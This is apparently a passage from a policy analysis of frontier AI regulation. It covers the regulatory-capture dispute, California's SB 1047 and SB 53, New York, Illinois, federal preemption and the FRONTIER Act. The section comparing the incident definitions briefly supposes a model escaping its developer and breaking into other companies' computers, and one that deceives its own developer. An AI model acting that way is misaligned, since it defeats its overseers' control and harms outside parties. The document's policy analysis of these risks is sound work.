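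According to Romero, China's president, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to exclude China. Chinese officials, at least in public, did not treat the plan as good for China, though they may have been reacting mostly to the export controls.

### Start-ups and the size of a company

An audit costs a company about the same whether it has ten customers or ten million. Sacks made this point against Amodei's November plan, writing that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process (Axios, *Behind the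 Curtain*, 2026).

The worry has a historical precedent in the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. A body that must approve each new entrant can protect incumbents even if no one planned it.

Legislators usually respond by exempting small developers, which spares them the cost of audits. Most often the exemption depends on computing, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's SB 53 adds a revenue test and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

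The strength of the argument depends on where the threshold is set. On November 30, 2026, Sacks attacked a proposed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is fair against that number, which is also the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The objection is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which is ten times higher, and weaker still against a law with a revenue test.

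As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies. A business that customises a downloaded frontier model may be above the threshold from the start, so the law has to specify who is responsible for complying. Exemptions can also leave real dangers unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

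A better version of the start-up argument concerns the supply of models. Many start-ups build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a rule made Meta stop publishing its models, even a start-up exempt from every audit could lose the technology it builds on. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, have both warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The warnings may be correct, but both companies would profit from such a rule.

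Regulating only particular uses of AI, as some companies prefer, would shift costs toward the businesses that adapt models, many of which are small. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines this approach with a mathematical model in which the creator of a general-purpose technology chooses how safe and how capable to make it, and a specialist then adapts it for a market. In this model, a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no standard. Suitable standards for both can raise safety and performance together, because each is then committed to doing its part. This is a theoretical result, not evidence from real companies, but it casts doubt on the idea that regulating only uses is the cautious choice.

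### Existing law and voluntary promises

Sacks argues that developers already have strong reasons to be careful, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and because customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Liability has advantages over audits, since it needs no new agency and its cost rises with the harm a product does, so a start-up with a harmless product pays little.

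But courts award damages only after the harm has happened. A large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay, which weakens its incentive to prevent one. Victims would have to prove that the model caused their loss. Customers can't punish a company for a dangerous model it uses only internally. Amodei holds that the country needs both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz quotes and supports this view.

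Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object that existing laws were written for other purposes and other industries. They cite the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026. The government lifted the controls within weeks, after informal negotiations. In that case, existing law gave the government power over a frontier developer but did not give the company or the public a predictable procedure.

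Voluntary promises are quicker to make and easier to update than statutes, but they are also easy to abandon, and competition gives each company a reason to do so. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the White House accord of September 2026 but warned that one company abandoning its commitments would be enough to endanger the public. He wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Without a law that binds its rivals too, Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

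Mowshowitz adds that the laboratories have not fully delivered the "employee-like access" they promised to outside evaluators, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He is almost as doubtful about legal duties, noting that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own decisions.

### Amodei's plan and the accusation of capture

Amodei published his plan for federal legislation on November 30, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes its five parts:

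- Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model, including those they use only internally.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as examiners do in banks.
- Developers would observe the waiting period before a new model helped to build its successor.
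- A qualified agency could stop a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the powers to block training come close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, and he would leave developers liable for harm even if they had complied with every rule.

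Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", an accusation he had been making against Anthropic since at least October 2025. He makes his fullest case in his September post, where he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and so can slow down whenever they like. He writes that they are asking for antitrust exemptions to form a cartel, and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He says they also want evaluators from METR, a nonprofit he considers too close to Anthropic's staff and investors, to police competitors that are not at the frontier.

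The complaint about evaluators is his strongest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even if its staff are scrupulous, a public regulator shouldn't depend on an evaluator with such ties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government staff could do the assessments instead, perhaps faster than private firms.

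The complaint about liability doesn't apply to the November plan, under which compliance gives no protection from lawsuits. It applies better to OpenAI, which supported the Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for disasters.

A company that slows down alone may lose its place, which is the obvious objection to Sacks's advice to "go ahead" and slow down. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a delay of six weeks is substantial. Sacks wrote in September that if the companies didn't slow down by themselves, everyone would know that this was a bid for capture. Both companies have since reported delays, but he has repeated the accusation. The delays were short, so he could reply that they hardly count.

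Amodei's plan might protect Anthropic from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race, and a speed limit for everyone tends to preserve the leader's position. But capability thresholds would stop the most capable models first, which would let followers catch up. The effect on competition depends on details that Amodei hasn't settled, such as where the thresholds lie and whether they apply to open-weight models. Congress has not enacted any part of the plan, so it is not yet an example of regulatory capture.

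Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf agrees that the industry needs regulation but objects to letting the leading company shape it. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development is not enough and wants to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Safety research as a way to avoid binding rules

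Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give a different reason from Sacks's for distrusting the laboratories' safety work. They argue that companies use safety techniques to keep regulation weak. They build on the work of the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which puts conduct beyond an existing law's reach, from change, which secures a more favourable law. He thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that companies also pursue it through technology, including open-source releases, alignment methods and the tests that developers run on their models.

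According to one account, companies first present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous. They base voluntary policies on these tests, promising specific safeguards if a model reaches a given capability. At the same time, they describe the science of testing as "nascent" and argue that governments should fund more research before legislating. In this account, the research then makes the tests look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for leaving the voluntary policies in place.

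In 2023 OpenAI urged the US government to help develop "nascent" evaluation methods. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Anthropic stated in 2023 that its safety policy would not alter current uses of its model Claude. Yew and Judge compare company-backed evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis, which banks paid to rate their bonds. Anthropic is now paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative.

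Yew and Judge don't argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone or that the companies are insincere, and they don't show that a company's arguments changed a particular law. Google, for instance, asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final text partly exempts it, but universities and volunteer programmers also had reasons to want an exemption. Testing was in fact immature in 2024, so a detailed statute could have locked in bad tests.

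Anthropic's later conduct fits the theory less well. Its June 2026 policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asks for government power to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A company that used safety science only to avoid binding rules would not ask for that. OpenAI's essay of November 30 is very close to the pattern Yew and Judge describe. It calls for shared limits on superintelligence but names no government role and no means of enforcement, as Parekh notes.

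Other requests for regulation have plain commercial explanations. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives who had funded Trump's deregulation push wanted a formal framework by June 2026, after the export controls on Anthropic and a government-managed launch of an OpenAI model. Regulation had become a way for them to limit the government's discretion. Amodei's plan includes a similar request for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Clear procedures benefit both companies and the public, but a procedure can also be too weak to stop anything, and a frontier developer could sincerely support such a procedure while giving up very little. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one proposed framework in which federal evaluators must test each model before release but cannot block it,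 and the developer may go ahead if the evaluators miss a deadline.

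## State laws on frontier AI: what changed between the bill and the law

Companies often put their objections to a state bill in letters. Comparing these letters with successive versions of the bill shows which clauses a company wanted removed and whether lawmakers removed them. California has the best records for this, because its governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024 and signed a much milder one a year later.

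### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

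If the model posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing it, or from using it internally except for training and testing. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Under the bill, the state attorney general could have sued for damages, or for a court order before any harm occurred. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

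Most of the industry fought the bill. Meta wrote that it would deter innovation and discourage developers from releasing models openly, and Google said it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter from the incubator Y Combinator saying that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this. The bill at that stage made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, which is different from failing to anticipate misuse.

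Andreessen Horowitz led an all-out campaign against the bill, according to The American Prospect. In *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, said it would duplicate federal work, and asked for a veto. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they raise questions of national security. It cited letters against the bill from Representative Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress. The American Prospect reports that the delegation's letter echoed much of the industry's language, so the lawmakers' support for OpenAI's position was not entirely independent.

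The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored it. Astral Codex Ten notes that Elon Musk's xAI also supported the bill. Many opponents had called it a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulator, but Astral Codex Ten points out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it. This is a good answer to the accusation, because the companies with most to gain from keeping out rivals evidently thought the bill would hurt them more than it helped.

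Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a trade group that did. Members don't always share their trade group's position, and Anthropic's own position on the bill was more complicated.

### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made a long list of changes. The main change would stop the state from dictating what a safety plan must contain. Developers would write and publish their own plans. Before any harm occurred, the state would punish them only in narrow cases, chiefly for failing to publish or follow a plan or for lying about it. In exchange, a developer would share liability if a defect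 in its plan contributed to a catastrophe.

Lawmakers amended the bill in August. They removed a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurs, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. There is unusually direct evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments. It had requested changes in writing weeks earlier, and Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the amendments took its concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

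In a second letter, sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between its proposal and the original bill, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which slightly overstates Anthropic's position. In the same letter, Dario Amodei argued that because safety science is immature, legislation should be cautious but should also push companies to invest in that science, which he credited SB 1047 with doing.

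### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected in his veto message that it regulated models by their size and cost, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also said that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he rejected the main argument of OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

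OpenAI therefore got the result it wanted, although Newsom did not officially adopt its argument. But his stated reasons are hard to accept in full. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and is even narrower, because it reserves its main duties for developers with high revenue. If he had thought that SB 1047 covered too few models, he would have had no reason to sign SB 53. He more likely objected to how much SB 1047 required of developers.

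It is less clear why Newsom objected. He had warned in May 2024, months before most of the letters reached him, that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by overregulating. His veto message opens by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That looks like structural power, since a governor who is proud of an industry worries about losing it. But OpenAI's letter had warned that engineers and companies would leave the state, and the campaign against the bill was very public by the time of the veto. Nobody can say how much of Newsom's worry came from the state's economy and how much came from the letters and the campaign.

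### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. Wiener then wrote SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) differs from SB 1047 in almost every clause that could have cost a developer much money.

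| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | Safety plan, risk assessment and safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published safety framework and a report on each model |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
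| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Liability for harm | State can sue for damages | Nothing beyond existing law |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law does not ban the release of any model, so releasing a dangerous model violates it only if the developer's framework promised to hold such a model back. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

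The definition of an incident changed even more than the deadline. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report any theft of a model, failure of its controls or unprompted behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model escaped from its developer and broke into other companies' computers without injuring anyone, the loss-of-control clause would not apply. Regulators most need to hear about near misses, but SB 53 covers only those in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

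### Who weakened SB 53

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger than the signed law. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a duty to disclose whether a developer could shut its model down after a critical incident, but the signed law has no such duty. By September, lawmakers had made several cuts "to address opposition concerns" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use internally, and could send confidential summaries to the state instead.

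The committee lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposing the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate, as opposing it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The list of opponents that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) compiled on September 9 consists of business associations and includes no frontier developer, though a company that disliked SB 53 could have opposed it through its trade group.

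By the standard of Carpenter and Moss, this is the best evidence of influence in the California record. Legislative staff wrote that lawmakers had weakened the bill because of objections, and the objectors were mostly industry groups. The working group's report also provides a rough measure of the public interest. According to the bill's sponsors, the report called for thresholds that the state could adapt over time, and an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general do this by regulation. The September version only requires a state department to send recommendations to the legislature each year.

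But Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and Wiener might have accepted the same cuts to avoid a second veto, even without pressure from TechNet. The weakened SB 53 still imposed duties where California had none before.

Anthropic's letter of July 2024 gives another way to test the text. Most of what the company failed to get in SB 1047 appears in SB 53:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Met in SB 1047? | Met in SB 53? |
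|---|---|---|
| No new agency for frontier models | Partly | Yes |
| Narrow limits on penalties before any harm | Partly | Yes |
| No uniform pricing rule for computing | Yes | Yes |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | No | Yes |
| 15 days to report an incident | No | Yes |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | No | Yes |
| Exemption for US military and intelligence operations | No | Yes |
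| Safety plan counts when courts decide liability for a catastrophe | Yes | No |

Anthropic supported SB 53 even though it omitted one of the company's requests, the only one that would have exposed it to lawsuits. Anthropic had called this request "the core of the proposal" and said it would make companies take their own plans seriously. In August 2024 it also warned that, without such an incentive, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval.

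The comparison shows that the final law requires little that a willing developer had not already offered. It does not show that Anthropic wrote the law. The letter concerned a different bill, and several of its requests, such as a longer reporting deadline, would have suited every developer. The committee's list of September cuts does not include liability, so Wiener had probably left it out from the start, when he built the bill around the transparency that the working group recommended.

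### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. New York governors often bargain over a bill after it passes. The governor agrees to sign it, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill with the changes she wants, which are called chapter amendments.

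Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State New York (2025) reported that at first legislators refused to accept so much weakening and Hochul treated the draft as her best offer, but legislative leaders eventually won some stronger terms. She signed the act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

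The legislature's version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also delayed enforcement until January 2027 and defined a large developer by annual revenue of more than $500 million instead of by computing power. Under the new definition, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trains very large models is not a large developer if its revenue is below that threshold. In California, such a company escapes the main duties but must still publish a basic report on each model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the New York and California laws still differ.

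Two details suggest that the industry was behind the New York changes. City & State New York writes that California had changed SB 53 "at the behest of" powerful AI developers, and Hochul's draft brought the result of those changes to New York. The industry may therefore not have needed to win the same concessions again. Axios also describes intense lobbying in the states at the time.

Hochul may have had other reasons for replacing the bill. According to MultiState, she has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors and has changed about one in seven of the bills sent to her, so amending the RAISE Act was not unusual. But such amendments range from technical fixes to serious dilution, and replacing an entire bill is at the far end of that range. She also had a respectable reason to want a law like California's, because two similar laws are easier to obey than two different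 ones. President Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws that same month, so a shared approach with California may have seemed easier to defend. The near-verbatim copying does not show who asked for the text, and without letters like Anthropic's, it is not possible to say which of these explanations mattered most.

### Connecticut and Illinois

Technology companies do not always get their way in the states. In Connecticut, the trade group CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, but he signed it on May 27, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The Office of Governor Ned Lamont announced the signing on June 2 in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).

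SB 5 is a weak example for frontier AI, however. Most of its 39 sections cover companion chatbots, hiring software, social media and labels for AI-generated content. Its frontier provisions protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The law therefore requires little of companies that train frontier models. A year earlier, a different AI bill passed the state senate but collapsed after Lamont threatened to veto it because it might hamper innovation. So CCIA lost to a governor who had already shown he would block a bill he thought too strict.

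On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which took much from the California and New York laws but added annual independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither earlier law requires them. California had removed audits from SB 53 because of opposition, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

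In 2024 OpenAI argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. In April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could help to create "a de facto national direction" by adopting aligned laws, as the Springfield Business Journal reported. By then Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but two large states had. A third, similar law burdened OpenAI much less than a different one would have. The company also supported the separate Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for disasters.

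The Illinois audits are milder than those proposed in SB 1047 in 2024. Under that bill, an auditor would have judged whether a developer had met every requirement, including the duty of reasonable care, a standard that Anthropic had complained was too vague. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published framework, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

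A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit easily. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). By then Congress may have overridden the state laws, in which case supporting the law in 2026 would have committed companies to little.

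Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The similarities between the laws' main duties are more noticeable than the differences, which weakens the industry's complaint that every state wants something different.

### The laws in practice

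By December 2026, only California's law had been in force long enough to judge, and little evidence was available. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts a portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports. The reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The state doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 1, 2027, so outsiders can't tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none.

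The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law, and no penalty had become public by early December.

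Enforcement also needs staff. The California Department of Justice estimated that enforcing an earlier version of the bill would require eight positions and about $2 million a year, and said it could not absorb the cost. Anthropic alone spent slightly more than that annual amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

The large developers had promised to publish frameworks before any state required them to. Anthropic's July 2024 letter lists its own policy alongside those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and notes that 16 companies had committed at a summit in Seoul that May to publish one. The California legislature wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law's sponsors promoted it by arguing that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily.

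SB 53 turned developers' voluntary safety promises into legal duties and added a few that the usual voluntary frameworks lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers. They can no longer lawfully mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law probably matters most for developers whose earlier frameworks were vague or missing. The clearest visible change among the leading developers, Anthropic's separate framework for complying with SB 53, is modest. No developer is publicly known to have delayed a release or strengthened a safeguard because a state law required it.

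## Congress and the attempt to override state AI laws

A trade group that opposes state AI laws can fight them one at a time or ask Congress to override them all. Industry groups have asked Congress to do this several times since 2025. By early December 2026, Congress had neither agreed nor passed its own rules for frontier developers.

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an effort to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. President Trump and the US Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium.

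House Republicans put the moratorium into that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need, but the "Byrd rule" keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around the rule, the Senate Commerce Committee required states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted federal broadband funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

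Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it publicly, so the frontier developers were not united. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then backed out and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

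Not all 99 senators in the majority opposed preemption, since Cruz himself voted with them after the compromise collapsed. Supporters of preemption tried again within months through the annual defence bill and failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In March 2026 Blackburn proposed her own preemption bill, which added protections for children, creative work and conservative speech. She had apparently objected more to the moratorium's terms than to overriding state laws.

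### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sought to override state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to list the ones it considered "onerous". States with laws on that list would lose access to BEAD money for purposes other than building networks. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition five months earlier.

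To defeat a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. That is difficult when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

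By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado nevertheless replaced its 2024 AI Act after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. It relies mainly on notices, and EPIC complained that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once. The original act dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, so replacing it matters little for frontier models.

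In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. In late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the FTC's theory or the task force would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

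The White House had more success opposing a state bill in Utah. HB 286, from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In a letter on February 12, 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

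This is better evidence of federal power over state frontier laws than the Colorado case, although the letter had no legal force and a Republican legislature has its own reasons to listen to a Republican president. The effect may not last, because Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

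### The White House framework and the June draft

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework called for preemption of state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but would let states keep their general laws, zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. It opposed a new federal body to regulate AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. It also proposed protections for children, energy bills, and people's voices and likenesses. None of the protections Lennett lists dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

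The debate changed the next month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a remarkable shift since then, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI.

On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits every six months. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still regulate how people use them.

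*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. They were evidently willing to accept audits of the largest developers in exchange for preemption. The union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised the preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court to get state laws struck down. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

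### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on July 23. (Crowell & Moring date the act to June, but that is the date of the draft.) The act has three tiers, and each adds duties to the one before. Its financial tests cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
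|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside body to judge whether the framework is adequate, with a report at least every six months |

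The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. Its spending test would cover a laboratory that has little revenue but spends billions of dollars from investors, which New York's revenue test misses. Developers would have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and would have to report a stolen model even if nobody was hurt. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, the outside bodies would also judge whether a company's framework was good enough.

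The bill sets a loose standard for acceptable risk. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could carry more risk than a less useful one. An outside body could recommend changes and report a dangerous model to the government, but could not stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies would still decide whether to release a risky model, and that they have a strong incentive to do so.

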